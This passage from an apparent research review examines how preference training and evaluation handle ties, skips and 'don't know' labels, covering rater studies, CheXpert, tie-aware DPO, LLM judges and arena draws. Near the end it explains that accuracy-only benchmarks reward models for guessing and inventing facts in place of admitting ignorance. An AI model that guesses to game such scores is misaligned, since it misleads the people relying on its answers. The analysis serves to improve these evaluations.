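Developers who wanted to exclude inconsistent raters would have trouble finding them in advance, because demographics, politics and psychological traits explained almost none of the differences in consistency. Ghafouri and colleagues also didn't train a reward model on the filtered ratings, so they didn't test whether filtering would improve one.

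### The same question again

A more direct test is to ask the same person again after a delay. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people asked again after three days preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons (68%), and did so less often when their first preference was slight. With so few comparisons, the true rate could be anywhere from about 57% to 79%.

If people without a preference had tossed a coin each time, as in Converse's black-and-white model, 68% agreement would mean that 64% of the original choices were guesses. The real share is probably much lower, because participants could answer "about the same" the second time, which counted as a failure to repeat the choice. Some people may also have changed their minds for good reasons.

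People are inconsistent even about subjects they know well. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024), 200 people answered the same questionnaires twice, two weeks apart. They repeated their answers to 80% of General Social Survey questions but only 58% of questions about their own personality. They presumably still knew their own personalities, and many may have moved only to a neighbouring point on the scale. A low repeat rate is therefore weak evidence that raters lacked the information to judge.

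Changing the rating format can change people's answers as much as waiting three days. For *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) brought back 530 of the PRISM participants two years later. Each talked to four AI models, then rated them on sliders and ranked them in the same session. The top-rated model was also the top-ranked one 68.8% of the time, compared with 25% by chance.

The participants' general preferences seemed steadier. When they reread what they had written two years earlier about how an AI should behave, 92% agreed that it still reflected their preferences. Agreeing with an old statement is easier than reproducing it, so the 92% may overstate how stable their views were. Even someone who knows that they want honest, concise answers can be unsure which of two similar answers is better.

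A developer with a limited budget could have raters repeat a small share of their comparisons after a few days, with a "don't know" button added the second time. If raters who switched their preference used the button more often than those who didn't, that would be decent evidence that some of the switches came from guessing.

### Disagreement between raters

Raters also disagree with one another, and this is much easier to find because many datasets have several ratings of each item. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined the individual ratings behind two datasets, HelpSteer2 and MultiPref, including HelpSteer2 comparisons that NVIDIA had left out of its original release because the raters disagreed too much. The paper called a comparison diverging if raters preferred different answers and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. This applied to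 24% of comparisons in HelpSteer2 and 39% in MultiPref, which had four raters per comparison and allowed ties.

Three members of the team then labelled samples of these comparisons using a list of ten possible causes, and could assign several to one comparison. The most common causes were stylistic.

| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
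| Request open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements between raters reflect individual preferences, and that developers are wrong to treat them as noise. This seems right for many requests. For example, one rater may want a short answer about whether to give a gold or silver necklace, while another wants a page of advice.

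But the team inferred the causes from the texts, which show differences in length but not whether a rater lacked knowledge. Two raters who know nothing about a drug might both judge by length, one preferring the thorough answer and the other the short one. A researcher would see a disagreement about length, although neither rater could judge whether the advice was safe. None of the ten causes covers missing knowledge. The closest is errors in an answer, which the team notes can be hard for raters to detect.

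The conclusion therefore conflicts less with Ghafouri and colleagues' than it first appears. Raters who disagree with each other may have different preferences or be guessing, and a single rating from each can't show which. Asking each rater the same question again would help detect random guesses, but not a habit of picking the longer answer.

Zhang and colleagues also tested what reward models learn from disagreement. They trained models on each dataset and tested them on 500 comparisons held back from training. One type of model predicted each answer's helpfulness score on HelpSteer2's five-point scale. The table shows the average gap this model predicted between two answers when trained on scores combined across raters.

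| What the raters thought | Predicted gap |
|---|---|
| Agreed on the better answer | 1.57 |
| Mostly called it a tie | 0.86 |
| Disagreed | 1.22 |
| Disagreed, with strong preferences on both sides | 1.34 |

When raters disagreed strongly, the reward model still predicted a gap between the two answers' scores 85% as large as when raters agreed, and larger than when they judged the answers tied. A language model trained on these scores would learn to favour one group's preferred answer almost as strongly as if everyone had agreed.

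Training on every individual label didn't solve this. In MultiPref, it lowered the average probability that a Bradley-Terry model gave to its favoured answer from 79% to 67% when raters agreed, and from 66% to 58% when they mostly called a tie. The model became less confident overall, but it still made similar predictions for comparisons where raters diverged and comparisons where they agreed.

Zhang and colleagues' alternative predicts a range of rewards for each answer instead of a single score. It was better at distinguishing comparisons where raters diverged from those where they agreed, by 0.16 on AUROC, a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A developer can use it to find where raters are likely to disagree. But the range would be similar whether raters disagreed about values or guessed, so the developer would still have to find out which before deciding whether to offer users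 a choice of styles or hire a specialist.

### Ratings with an "unsure" button

A few datasets let raters express doubt. For *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023), US raters checked 350 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. The team removed 19 raters for poor work, leaving 104, who each rated every conversation. They answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" to 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation and similar problems.

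The team combined each rater's answers into one overall rating. The rating was "unsafe" if any answer was "yes", "unsure" if there was no "yes" but at least one "unsure", and "safe" if every answer was "no". Of the 36,400 overall ratings, just over 60% were "safe", 33% were "unsafe" and 6% were "unsure".

The 6% leaves out some "unsure" answers, because a rater who ticked "yes" for bias and "unsure" for misinformation counts only as "unsafe". Raters also reported whether they were familiar with the topic, which is a more direct measure of ignorance, but those answers don't affect the overall rating.

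Coding the "unsure" ratings differently changes the overall share of unsafe ratings by up to 6 percentage points. It could have a greater effect on majority verdicts in ordinary datasets, which have far fewer raters. The last column below is calculated for a dataset with five raters per conversation, assuming every conversation receives the three ratings in the same proportions as DICES overall.

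| "Unsure" counts as | Unsafe ratings | Conversations with an unsafe majority |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 33% | 20% |
| Missing | 35% | 21% |
| Unsafe | 39% | 30% |

Counting "unsure" as unsafe instead of safe would raise the number of unsafe verdicts by nearly half. The effect on real conversations could be smaller, because many are so clearly safe or unsafe that a few unsure raters wouldn't change the verdict. With all 104 raters, the way "unsure" is counted changes the verdict only when the other raters are almost evenly split. If 50 said unsafe, 48 said safe and 6 were unsure, the conversation would be safe when "unsure" counts as safe, and unsafe under the other two rules.

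DICES also includes safety labels from experts, which differed from the raters' majority verdict on 34% of conversations. The experts chose "unsafe" where the majority chose "safe" on 30% of conversations, and the reverse on 4%. Aroyo and colleagues regard safety as partly a matter of perspective, so the experts weren't necessarily right each time. But if the raters did miss dangers, most of them answered "no" when they could have answered "unsure". Recoding the 6% of ratings that were "unsure" therefore probably couldn't remove much of the disagreement with the experts.

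## Training experiments with ties, skips and uncertain labels

A few teams have measured how much the coding rule matters by training models on the same data several times and changing only how ties, skips or uncertain labels are handled. The clearest experiment comes from medicine and doesn't involve preferences.

### Five rules for an uncertain X-ray

In *CheXpert*, Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues (2019) trained models to read chest X-rays. They collected 224,316 images of 65,240 patients from Stanford Hospital and took the labels from the radiologists' original reports. A program searched each report for 14 findings and marked each finding positive, negative or uncertain. A phrase such as "no evidence of" produced a negative label, and "may represent" produced an uncertain one.

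Some findings had more uncertain labels than positive ones. For consolidation, in which material such as fluid fills part of the lung, 12.8% of X-ray studies were uncertain and 6.8% were positive. The team compared five coding rules:

- *Ignore*: leave the uncertain label out of the loss, but still train on the other findings for that X-ray.
- *Negative*: treat "uncertain" as "no".
- *Positive*: treat "uncertain" as "yes".
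- *Self-training*: train a model under the ignore rule, replace each uncertain label with that model's predicted probability, and train again.
- *Separate class*: predict "positive", "negative" and "uncertain" separately, then rescale the first two when using the model. A prediction of 20% positive, 30% negative and 50% uncertain becomes 40% positive.

The network and training process were the same each time. Three radiologists labelled 200 further studies for the comparison, and their majority vote counted as the truth. The table gives the AUROC, which measures how well the model ranks patients with the condition above those without it.

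| Finding | Ignore | Negative | Positive | Self-training | Separate class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atelectasis (partly collapsed lung) | 0.818 | 0.811 | 0.858 | 0.833 | 0.821 |
| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 0.828 | 0.840 | 0.832 | 0.831 | 0.854 |
| Consolidation | 0.938 | 0.932 | 0.899 | 0.939 | 0.937 |
| Edema (fluid in the lungs) | 0.934 | 0.929 | 0.941 | 0.935 | 0.928 |
| Pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) | 0.928 | 0.931 | 0.934 | 0.932 | 0.936 |
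| Average | 0.889 | 0.889 | 0.893 | 0.894 | 0.895 |

The choice of rule made little difference on average, but coding "uncertain" as positive gave the best result for atelectasis and the worst for consolidation. Irvin and colleagues attribute this to the way radiologists write reports. They often write that a shadow may be "atelectasis versus consolidation", and the program marks both findings as uncertain. The radiologists on the panel often decided that such patients had atelectasis and not consolidation. If four in five uncertain atelectasis labels were really positive, for example, coding them all as positive would get one in five wrong, compared with four in five if they were all coded as negative.

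The team also suspects that radiologists wrote "possible atelectasis" when they considered atelectasis the most likely finding. If so, many of the "uncertain" labels meant "probably yes".

For cardiomegaly, the uncertain label covered both borderline cases, where the report described a slightly enlarged heart, and reports that said only that the heart looked "stable" or unchanged, which doesn't show whether it was enlarged. Neither "yes" nor "no" suits this mixture, and treating "uncertain" as a separate class worked best.

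The evidence that the best rule varies by finding is good but not conclusive. The positive rule beat the negative rule for atelectasis (p = 0.03), and the separate class beat the ignore rule for cardiomegaly (p < 0.01). The differences for the other three findings, including the poor result for consolidation, could be due to chance. The team also chose which rules to test against each other after seeing which did best and worst, making a false positive more likely. It used its separate test set of 500 studies only to evaluate a final model that combined the best rule for each finding.

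AUROC measures only ranking, so it can miss a large shift in the predicted probabilities. The positive rule raises the apparent rate of atelectasis in the training data from 15.6% to 31.3%. A developer who withholds drug advice when the predicted probability of harm exceeds a fixed threshold would need to check the probabilities as well as the ranking.

The program left a finding blank if the report didn't mention it. These blanks seem to have become "negative" in the training labels, which had only three values whose shares add up to 100% for every finding. That is reasonable if radiologists mention every problem they see, but it is the same rule as counting "don't know" as "no". The three radiologists who supplied the correct answers also had no "can't tell" option. They chose from "present", "uncertain likely", "uncertain unlikely" and "absent", and the team counted "uncertain unlikely"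 as a "no".

An "ignore" rule can leave out only the uncertain label or the whole record. Irvin and colleagues left out only the label. *Chest X-ray Classification using Deep Convolution Models on Low-resolution images* (2025) describes the rule as leaving out every record with an uncertain label for any disease, which would discard about 16% of the studies because of atelectasis alone. A developer whose raters score accuracy, tone and safety has the same choice when a rater can't judge accuracy, and leaving out the whole response would discard the usable tone and safety ratings.

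### Simulated teachers who skip

In *B-Pref*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) tested ties and skips in preference learning without human raters. They trained simulated robots to walk or handle objects. A program called a teacher used the task's true reward to decide which of two short clips was better.

The perfect teacher always chose the clip with the higher reward. A second teacher called a tie if the rewards were close, which counted as half a vote for each clip. A third skipped the pair if both clips were poor, and the learning method discarded it. The thresholds for "close" and "poor" were 10% of the robot's current average reward per clip. If that average was 20 points, the second teacher called a tie when the rewards differed by less than 2, and the third skipped the pair when neither clip reached 2.

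Robots learned better from the teachers who called ties or skipped than from the perfect teacher over ten runs on a four-legged walking task, one of the harder ones. All three teachers worked fairly well on the other tasks. Results were often poor when the teacher could be wrong, either by reversing 10% of its answers or by choosing at random with Bradley-Terry probabilities.

One likely reason a perfect teacher could be less useful is that it gives a full vote to a clip that is only slightly better. The reward model then has to separate two nearly identical clips as if the difference were important, which labeling them a tie avoids.

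Lee and colleagues also compared ways of choosing which clips to show the teacher. Choosing the pairs for which the reward model's predictions were least certain produced more ties than other methods, but it also produced better walking. A real tie is worth collecting because it shows that the two scores should be close. In the complaints data, by contrast, an abstention left the developer with no label.

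These results don't extend to raters who lack knowledge. The simulated teachers knew the true reward of every clip and skipped pairs because both clips were bad. Lee and colleagues call such pairs "incomparable", although a teacher that knows both rewards could compare them. A rater who can't see what the robot is doing would skip good and bad clips alike. *RIME* (2024), a later method for learning from unreliable preferences, reuses the same definitions, so its skips don't represent ignorance either.

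### Tie-aware training for language models

In the first of three tests of their tie-aware reward model, Liu, Ge and Zhu used an invented reward function, so they knew the correct gaps. They trained one network on data with ties and another on the same data with each tie settled at random. The tie-aware network's gaps were more accurate, but only by 0.02 to 0.04 on average. For the tie rates they used, the theoretical limits on the shrinkage run from 0.22 to 1.62.

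They then used Anthropic's published human comparisons, which contain no ties. They assumed that some of the recorded choices were random picks between equal answers, and enlarged the gaps to compensate. For a very small language model, accuracy on held-out comparisons rose from 53.3% to between 55.8% and 60.4%, depending on the assumed tie rate. All the reported accuracies are multiples of 1/240, which suggests a test of only 240 comparisons, so even the largest gain could be chance. With a larger model, AI judges preferred the corrected version's answers 54% to 56% of the time. These percentages exclude comparisons that the judges called ties or refused to evaluate.

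The third test required data with ties, so the researchers used two AI models, Llama 3 70B and Qwen2 72B, to judge whether the answers in each human comparison were equally good. Llama labeled 847 of more than 160,000 pairs as ties, and Qwen labeled 3,553. So few ties would barely affect training, so the researchers built datasets with a larger share of ties. The tie-aware method did better as that share rose, and it clearly beat the standard method when every pair was a tie.

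This last comparison favours the tie-aware method, because the standard one has to learn a winner for pairs that the labeller considered equal. The benefit in ordinary data would depend on how often people call ties. People seem to call them much more often than these AI models do, since 18% of comparisons were ties in the dataset of answers to participants' own ChatGPT questions. Liu, Ge and Zhu say their main limitation is the lack of human-labelled ties.

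Half-votes are a simpler approach. Liu, Pan and colleagues reported that finer-grained labels improved their reward models and that including some tied pairs improved them further.

### Dropping ties or modelling them

*On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* gives the most detailed comparison of rules for ties. It extends direct preference optimisation (DPO), in which an answer's reward depends on how much more likely the language model has become to write it. The team built its own tied pairs. For Chinese-to-English translation, a model wrote 32 translations of each sentence and an automatic measure scored them. The best and worst translations formed a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores formed a tied pair. This gave about 16,000 pairs of each kind.

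The team compared three treatments of the tied pairs: dropping them, giving a full vote to the version with the slightly higher score, and modelling them as ties. Giving full votes made translations worse than dropping the ties did. Modelling the ties brought quality back to about the same level as dropping them, and the model moved less far from its original behaviour, which developers often want so that it doesn't lose other abilities. The results were similar for French-to-English translation and for summaries. The methods that modelled ties didn't raise the best quality achieved.

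The treatments differed more on new pairs. The next table shows how often each model correctly identified clear and tied translation pairs under the Rao-Kupper formula. The last column shows how widely each model's predicted reward gaps varied on tied pairs, where the gap should be near zero.

| Treatment of tied pairs in training | Clear pairs identified | Tied pairs identified | Standard deviation of gaps on tied pairs |
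|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped | 87.1% | 33.1% | 13.2 |
| Full vote for the higher score | 72.0% | 62.1% | 4.8 |
| Modelled as ties | 74.5% | 71.7% | 1.3 |

A gap of 13 means near certainty, so a model trained without ties usually had an extreme preference between two equally good translations. Dropping ties is therefore a worse choice for a developer who wants to know when the model has no good reason to prefer either answer. Dropping "don't know" responses may have the same drawback, because the reward model could then be confident about the questions that raters couldn't answer. Modelling those responses as ties would make the model less confident, but would also train it to score the answers as equally good.

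Besides the Rao-Kupper formula, the team tried one that Roger Davidson published in 1970. It makes a tie's probability proportional to the geometric mean of the two answers' chances of winning, and it has a convenient property:

P(A over B) / P(B over A) = e^(a − b)

If this formula is right, the votes that remain after dropping ties still give the correct gap, but under the Rao-Kupper formula they exaggerate it. At the setting used in these experiments, where two equal answers tie half the time, a true gap of 2.20 would be estimated as 3.04. The two formulas performed about equally well in training, so these experiments don't show which describes ties better. Human data would be needed to decide between them, and Chatbot Arena votes fit both so far. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* reports a correlation of −0.575 between the tie rate and the margin between two models, and both formulas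 predict fewer ties as the margin grows.

The summary results seem to conflict with OpenAI's earlier finding, but the two teams measured different outcomes and removed different comparisons. Both started with OpenAI's summary comparisons. Without low-confidence choices, OpenAI's reward models became worse at predicting people's choices, whereas dropping "tied" pairs improved the new summaries written by the DPO-trained model. OpenAI's low-confidence choices came from hesitant people, who may still have known something. The DPO team had no human ties to use, so it first trained a model on all the comparisons and then, for each prompt, labeled the pair with the smallest predicted gap a tie.

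### What a model learns from a tie

A model can also learn from ties which features to ignore. *tie training can make dpo rlhf trained ais generalize better*, a post on the forum LessWrong about a paper from the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), describes an experiment in which a small Llama model chose between two hotels for a user. The researchers argue that preference training can make a model rely on features that merely tend to accompany good answers, and that training on ties reduces this reliance.

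The drug example shows how it works. Suppose the reward is

reward = u × accuracy + v × polish

and two answers give the same correct advice, but one is better written. The gap between them is *v* times the difference in polish. Training on a tie pulls this gap towards zero, so it reduces *v*, and the model relies less on polish when it judges other answers.

The same training could do harm if raters called a tie because they couldn't tell which advice was safe. Suppose both answers are equally polished but one contains a dangerous error. The gap is then *u* times the difference in accuracy, and training on the tie reduces *u*. The model would learn from the raters' ignorance that accuracy doesn't matter. A reply under the post acknowledges that tie training can't correct errors that remain after careful inspection. It should therefore work best when raters could have noticed any difference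 that mattered.

### Small labellers that stay silent

*When Labelers Stay Silent*, a 2026 ICML paper, makes the strongest claim for ties. Its method lets labellers stay silent when two answers are too close to separate, and counts each silence as a tie. It then sorts the ties into "both good" and "both bad", and trains on them with objectives meant to steer the model towards high-reward answers while limiting unreliable updates. According to the paper, labels from small AI models that could stay silent produced better-aligned systems than forced choices by large AI models or human experts.

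The paper concludes that respecting a labeller's "resolution limit", the smallest difference it can reliably detect, matters more than having a more capable labeller. But its comparison changes both the labeller and the available answers, and human experts who could stay silent might have done best. To separate the two effects, researchers would need to test small and expert labellers, each with and without the option to stay silent, and use the same training objective for all labellers who had that option.

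Counting silence as a tie also means that the same two answers can be labelled equal by one labeller and unequal by another. Suppose one answer to a question about a drug is better than the other by 1.5 points. An expert who can detect differences above 0.5 chooses the better answer, but a small model that can detect only differences above 2 stays silent. Training on that silence as a tie pulls the learned gap towards zero. This may still do less damage than training on a wrong guess, so the method could beat forced choice while teaching the trained model something false about the pairs that the labeller didn't understand.

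Sorting the ties adds another risk, because judging both answers good takes more knowledge than calling them tied. A labeller who doesn't know that two drugs interact might mark two dangerous answers as "both good", and training could then make both more likely.

The reported gains are evidence that forcing raters to choose makes results worse. They don't show that "I don't know which is better" and "they are equally good" can share a label without loss, because the method never separates the two.

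### Finding ties in forced choices

Another approach leaves the form unchanged and looks for hidden ties in the recorded choices. *PLC-DPO* (2026) estimates how likely each recorded preference is to be reversed or a tie, and reduces the effect of probable ties on training. To test it, the team replaced up to 30% of the pairs in UltraFeedback, a dataset of answers scored by an AI model, with pairs whose scores were equal. The method's advantage over standard DPO grew as the share of ties rose. The method also rated ties as more likely in new pairs with small score differences, although the team accepts that such differences are an imperfect guide to ambiguity.

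This could help a developer who has only old forced-choice data, but it is unlikely to reveal when raters didn't know the answer. A pair of drug answers can differ greatly in quality even if every rater guessed. Forced choices alone don't contain enough information to identify those guesses, as with the 74% share in the earlier example. In *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, Saravanan, Salla and Kota distinguish the overall direction of preference from lasting disagreement and from responses that a two-option form hides. They prove that anonymous forced choices determine the overall direction exactly, but the hidden responses are harder to recover.

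### The missing comparison

Few of these experiments used doubts that people had expressed.

| Experiment | Who or what supplied the ties or uncertain labels | What they represented |
|---|---|---|
| Irvin and colleagues | Radiologists' reports, read by a program | Likely findings, borderline cases and missing information |
| Lee and colleagues | Simulated teachers that knew the true reward | Close rewards, or two poor clips |
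| Liu, Ge and Zhu | Simulated labels, then Llama 3 and Qwen2 | Answers judged equally good |
| *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* | Automatic scores or a trained model's reward gaps | Close scores |
| *PLC-DPO* | Pairs with equal scores | Equal scores |
| *When Labelers Stay Silent* | Small AI models, for the main claim | Differences too small for the labeller to detect |

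Takeoka and colleagues' experiment with photographs of dogs and wolves is closer to the problem, because real people answered "unsure" while looking at the photographs. However, the form had no separate option for an animal that looked equally like a dog and a wolf.

No published experiment seems to have compared training models on separate "tie" and "can't tell" labels with training them on the two merged. Christiano and colleagues collected both labels in 2017 and treated them differently in training, but they didn't report results for any other way of handling them.

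Some recent forms offer a tie but still use one option for both "I don't know" and another judgement. In *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026), people with science or engineering degrees compared AI answers to evaluate a training method. They could choose "Tie" or "Both bad / cannot judge". The second option gave the same label to answers they confidently judged wrong and answers they could not assess. The annotators saw a reference answer, so they may rarely have chosen this option because they lacked knowledge.

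*From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) argues that ties aren't noise and should be kept separate from disagreement between raters. It interprets several people choosing "tie" for the same pair as a sign that they are all indifferent. This interpretation is sound if they understood both answers, but on a form without a "can't tell" button, ten raters with no medical knowledge might also all choose "tie" for two medical answers.

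The missing experiment would be fairly simple. A developer could collect comparisons with both buttons and train three reward models on the same responses, counting "can't tell" as a tie for the first, dropping it for the second, and replacing it with a specialist's judgement for the third. Specialists would also label a separate set of comparisons for testing. With raters like those in the earlier drug example, counting "can't tell" as a tie should give a gap of about 1.05, and dropping it should give 2.20. The developer would need to report results for each subject separately, because good scores on questions that everyone can judge could hide a large difference on medical ones, much as the averages did for the X-rays.

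## How judges and benchmarks score non-answers

After training a model, developers grade its answers, often using another language model as the judge. They usually check a model judge against human ratings first, so how they record a rater's doubts can affect which judge they choose. The model being tested may also say "I don't know", and the benchmark's scoring rule determines how much credit that response gets.

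### Judges checked against forced ratings

Developers usually choose an LLM judge by having several people rate each item, treating the most common rating as correct, and picking the judge that agrees with it most often. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, study items for which more than one rating is defensible, which they call rating indeterminacy. For example, a joke may be insulting in one culture and affectionate in another, so a careful rater could accept both "yes" and "no" to the question "Is this toxic?" A forced-choice form makes the rater pick one, whereas the team's alternative, a "response set", lets raters tick every answer they find reasonable.

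Forcing a choice can favour the wrong judge, because people and models may choose differently when both answers are reasonable. Suppose both answers are reasonable for 30 comments out of 100, and people always pick "yes" for those. One judge correctly identifies all 30 and gets the other 70 right, but it picks "no" for the 30 when forced to choose, so it disagrees with people on 30 comments. Another judge gets 15 clear comments wrong but also picks "yes" for the 30, so it disagrees on only 15. A developer who selects the judge with fewer disagreements would choose the second, even though it is less accurate.

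Guerdan and colleagues tested nine commercial models as judges on 11 rating tasks. Judges selected using forced ratings performed up to 31% worse than those selected using response sets, though the typical loss may be much smaller.

*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), an earlier version of the team's paper, includes an example with real non-answers. It uses Civil Comments, a collection of online comments with toxicity ratings. The team could recover only three answers from the published data: "very toxic", "toxic", and a category that merged "not toxic" with "hard to say".

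The team had to assume how many people in the merged category would also have accepted "toxic" as reasonable. Suppose 30% of raters call a comment toxic and 70% are in the merged category. If none of the 70% would accept "toxic", the comment falls below a 50% cut-off. If three in ten of them would, the share of raters who accept "toxic" rises to 51% and the comment counts as toxic. The table shows how often two judges' decisions matched the human ratings under different assumptions.

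| Share of the merged category assumed to accept "toxic" | Claude Sonnet 3.5 | Mistral Small |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 61% | 6% |
| 10% | 66% | 26% |
| 20% | 68% | 52% |
| 30% | 55% | 84% |
| 40% | 42% | 100% |

Sonnet always ranks first on agreement with the majority rating, but Mistral Small is the better choice if the true share is 30% or more. Nobody can determine that share from data that merge "I don't know" with "probably not".

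Guerdan and colleagues prove that even when raters make no mistakes, forced ratings reveal the response sets only if the form has an option for every possible set. A yes/no form would need a "maybe" for when both answers are reasonable. In their simulations, collecting one rating per item with the extra option worked as well for selecting judges as collecting three per item without it, so adding the option could save money.

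Their model accounts for different interpretations, lapses of attention and the effect of having to choose, but it doesn't represent ignorance separately. A rater who knows nothing about two drugs might tick both "harmful" and "not harmful", and the developer would conclude that both ratings were defensible. A form for rating medical advice would still need a "can't judge" option next to "maybe".

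### Draws in arena votes

Sites such as Arena usually treat a tie between two models like a draw in chess when they rank them. Under the Elo system, a player rated 200 points above an opponent should win about 76% of the time. If one game can change a rating by up to 32 points, a draw moves 8 points from the higher-rated player to the lower-rated one. This makes sense if a draw is evidence that the two are closer in ability than their ratings indicate.

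Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, tested that assumption on about 160,000 votes from three Arena datasets, 30% to 40% of them draws. They predicted each vote from the ratings at that point, then compared results with and without letting draws change the ratings. Ignoring draws improved accuracy by 0.5% to 3% on average, depending on the rating system, even though the methods still had to predict draws. The gain is small. For example, accuracy rose from 46.3% to 47.3% for Bradley-Terry ratings of search models. But ignoring the same number of votes at random made almost no difference, so the gain came from ignoring draws, not from using fewer votes.

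Whether a comparison ends in a draw seems to depend more on the question than on the models. The team had GPT-4.1 rate 3,000 of the users' questions for difficulty and subjectivity. Draws were 37% more likely on the easiest questions and 35% more likely on the most objective ones. If someone asks for the capital of France, for example, a weak model and a strong one will both say Paris. The gap between the two models' ratings made hardly any difference, except that draws were 4% to 11% less likely among the most unequal tenth of pairings.

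This seems to conflict with *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, which found more ties between closely matched models. Both findings can be right, because averaging many votes for each pair of models can reveal a tendency too weak to predict a single vote.

Draws were not significantly more common on the hardest questions, though we would expect them to be if many came from visitors who couldn't judge the answers. This is only weak evidence against that explanation. GPT-4.1 rated how hard the questions were, which may differ from how hard the answers were to compare. Visitors who couldn't compare the answers may also have left or voted for the better-looking one.

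The result also doesn't mean that developers should drop ties when they train reward models. Two correct answers about Paris are equally good, even if one model is much better than the other. A tie on an easy question is therefore good evidence of how the answers compare, even though it is poor evidence of how the models compare.

### "Not supported" and "refuted"

Developers also use model judges to check facts. A common method splits a response into claims, looks for each claim in a set of documents, and labels it "supported" or "not supported". The "not supported" label covers both claims that the documents refute and claims they never mention.

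Suppose a chatbot says that two drugs are safe together. If a reference page lists the combination as dangerous, the page refutes the claim. If the page doesn't mention one of the drugs, the claim may still be true, but the judge has no evidence. A score that counts only supported claims treats these two cases the same. If two responses each contain ten claims, seven of them supported, both score 70%, even if the other three are refuted in one response and unmentioned in the other. The score doesn't show whether those three claims need correcting or a better search for evidence.

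*Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (Franzone, Noël et al., 2026) kept the two cases separate. Its judges labelled each legal answer "fully supported", "partially supported", "unsupported" or "contradicted" by the passages the answering model had received. They labelled correctness separately, because an answer can follow from those passages and still get the law wrong.

Merging the labels is reasonable when the task is to use only the documents provided, because a claim the documents don't mention then breaks the rules even if it is true. Merging is less suitable for measuring how often a model says false things. A developer who records both labels can combine them later, but can't separate a merged label without checking the claims again.

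### When a model judge chooses "unknown"

A third option, such as "Unknown", would let a model judge report missing evidence, but models may choose it for other reasons. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave three models 1,000 logic problems that asked whether a conclusion was true or false given some statements. When they added "Unknown" as an option, the models chose it 34.5% of the time, and average accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points to about 60%. The same change had little effect on four sets of multiple-choice questions.

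The team then replaced "Unknown" with an unrelated word, either "Triangular" or "Cerulean", and the models chose it almost as often. One model wrote that it would use "Cerulean" "as a placeholder for uncertainty".

The team then repeated the problems on which models had chosen "Unknown", this time without that option. The models got about 66% right, compared with 50% for random guessing. If they guessed at random whenever they couldn't solve a problem, they could solve about 32% of these problems, since 0.32 + 0.68/2 = 0.66.

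Ling and colleagues conclude that the extra option can itself make a model abstain on problems it could solve. Their figures support this, but also suggest that the models tended to abstain on problems they were more likely to get wrong. The 66% is well below the 79% that the models scored on all the problems when they had to choose, and when "Unknown" was available, they were right on about 91% of the problems they answered.

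In these datasets, "Unknown" is also the correct label for other problems, where the statements neither prove nor disprove the conclusion. A model that chooses it may have wrongly judged that the problem has no definite answer. This could explain why the models attributed at least 94.6% of their abstentions to the problem instead of to their own limits.

A developer therefore can't simply trust a model judge's "don't know". Asking again without that option would show whether the judge does better than chance on the items it skipped, and comparing its skips with specialists' ratings would show whether evidence was really missing. One index from Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, includes a related check, AA-Symmetry, which tests whether a model's decision stays the same when the options are reordered or reworded. Ling and colleagues found the effect weaker in larger models,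 so a developer would need to test the judge they plan to use.

### One point for a right answer, nothing for "I don't know"

The model being tested can also abstain. Suppose models A, B and C are each asked 100 factual questions, and C answers "I don't know" to all of them.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right / wrong / "I don't know" | 60 / 40 / 0 | 55 / 10 / 35 | 0 / 0 / 100 |
| Score if errors cost nothing | 60 | 55 | 0 |
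| Score if each error costs 1 point | 20 | 45 | 0 |
| Score if each error costs 9 points | −300 | −35 | 0 |
| Share of attempted answers that are right | 60% | 85% | none attempted |
| Wrong answers as a share of questions not answered correctly | 100% | 22% | 0% |

A leads B on accuracy, 60 to 55, but B leads 45 to 20 if each error loses a point. A has five more right answers than B but 30 more wrong ones, so B leads whenever the penalty per error is more than a sixth of a point. With a penalty of 9 points, C beats both despite giving no useful answers.

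In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that accuracy-only scoring helps explain why models keep making things up. They begin with the first stage of training, when a model learns from large amounts of text. Some facts, such as people's birthdays, follow no pattern a model could learn. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect the model to invent at least 20% of birthdays at this stage.

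Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but if "I don't know" scores zero, the same as a wrong answer, any guess that might be right has a higher expected score. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten popular benchmarks gave no credit for "I don't know". On the tenth, WildBench, a model grades answers from 1 to 10, and its instructions suggest that "I don't know" may score below a fair answer with invented details. Tuning a model to do well on these benchmarks therefore trains it to guess.

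The team, most of whom work at OpenAI, doubts that adding more tests for invented facts would help while the best-known benchmarks still reward guessing. They propose adding a penalty for errors to those benchmarks and stating in each question how confident the model should be before it answers. The penalty sets this confidence threshold, just as the crowdsourcing pay rules do. A tester could then ask the same questions at several thresholds and check whether the model abstains more as the threshold rises.

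### Evidence and objections

The argument proves that guessing raises an accuracy score, but doesn't test whether this is why real models guess. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence on this. It tested 20 models from 2024 and 2025 on 20 datasets with over 35,000 questions that a model shouldn't answer directly. In one example, an owner states a drug's dose per kilogram and asks how much to give a dog, but doesn't state the dog's weight.

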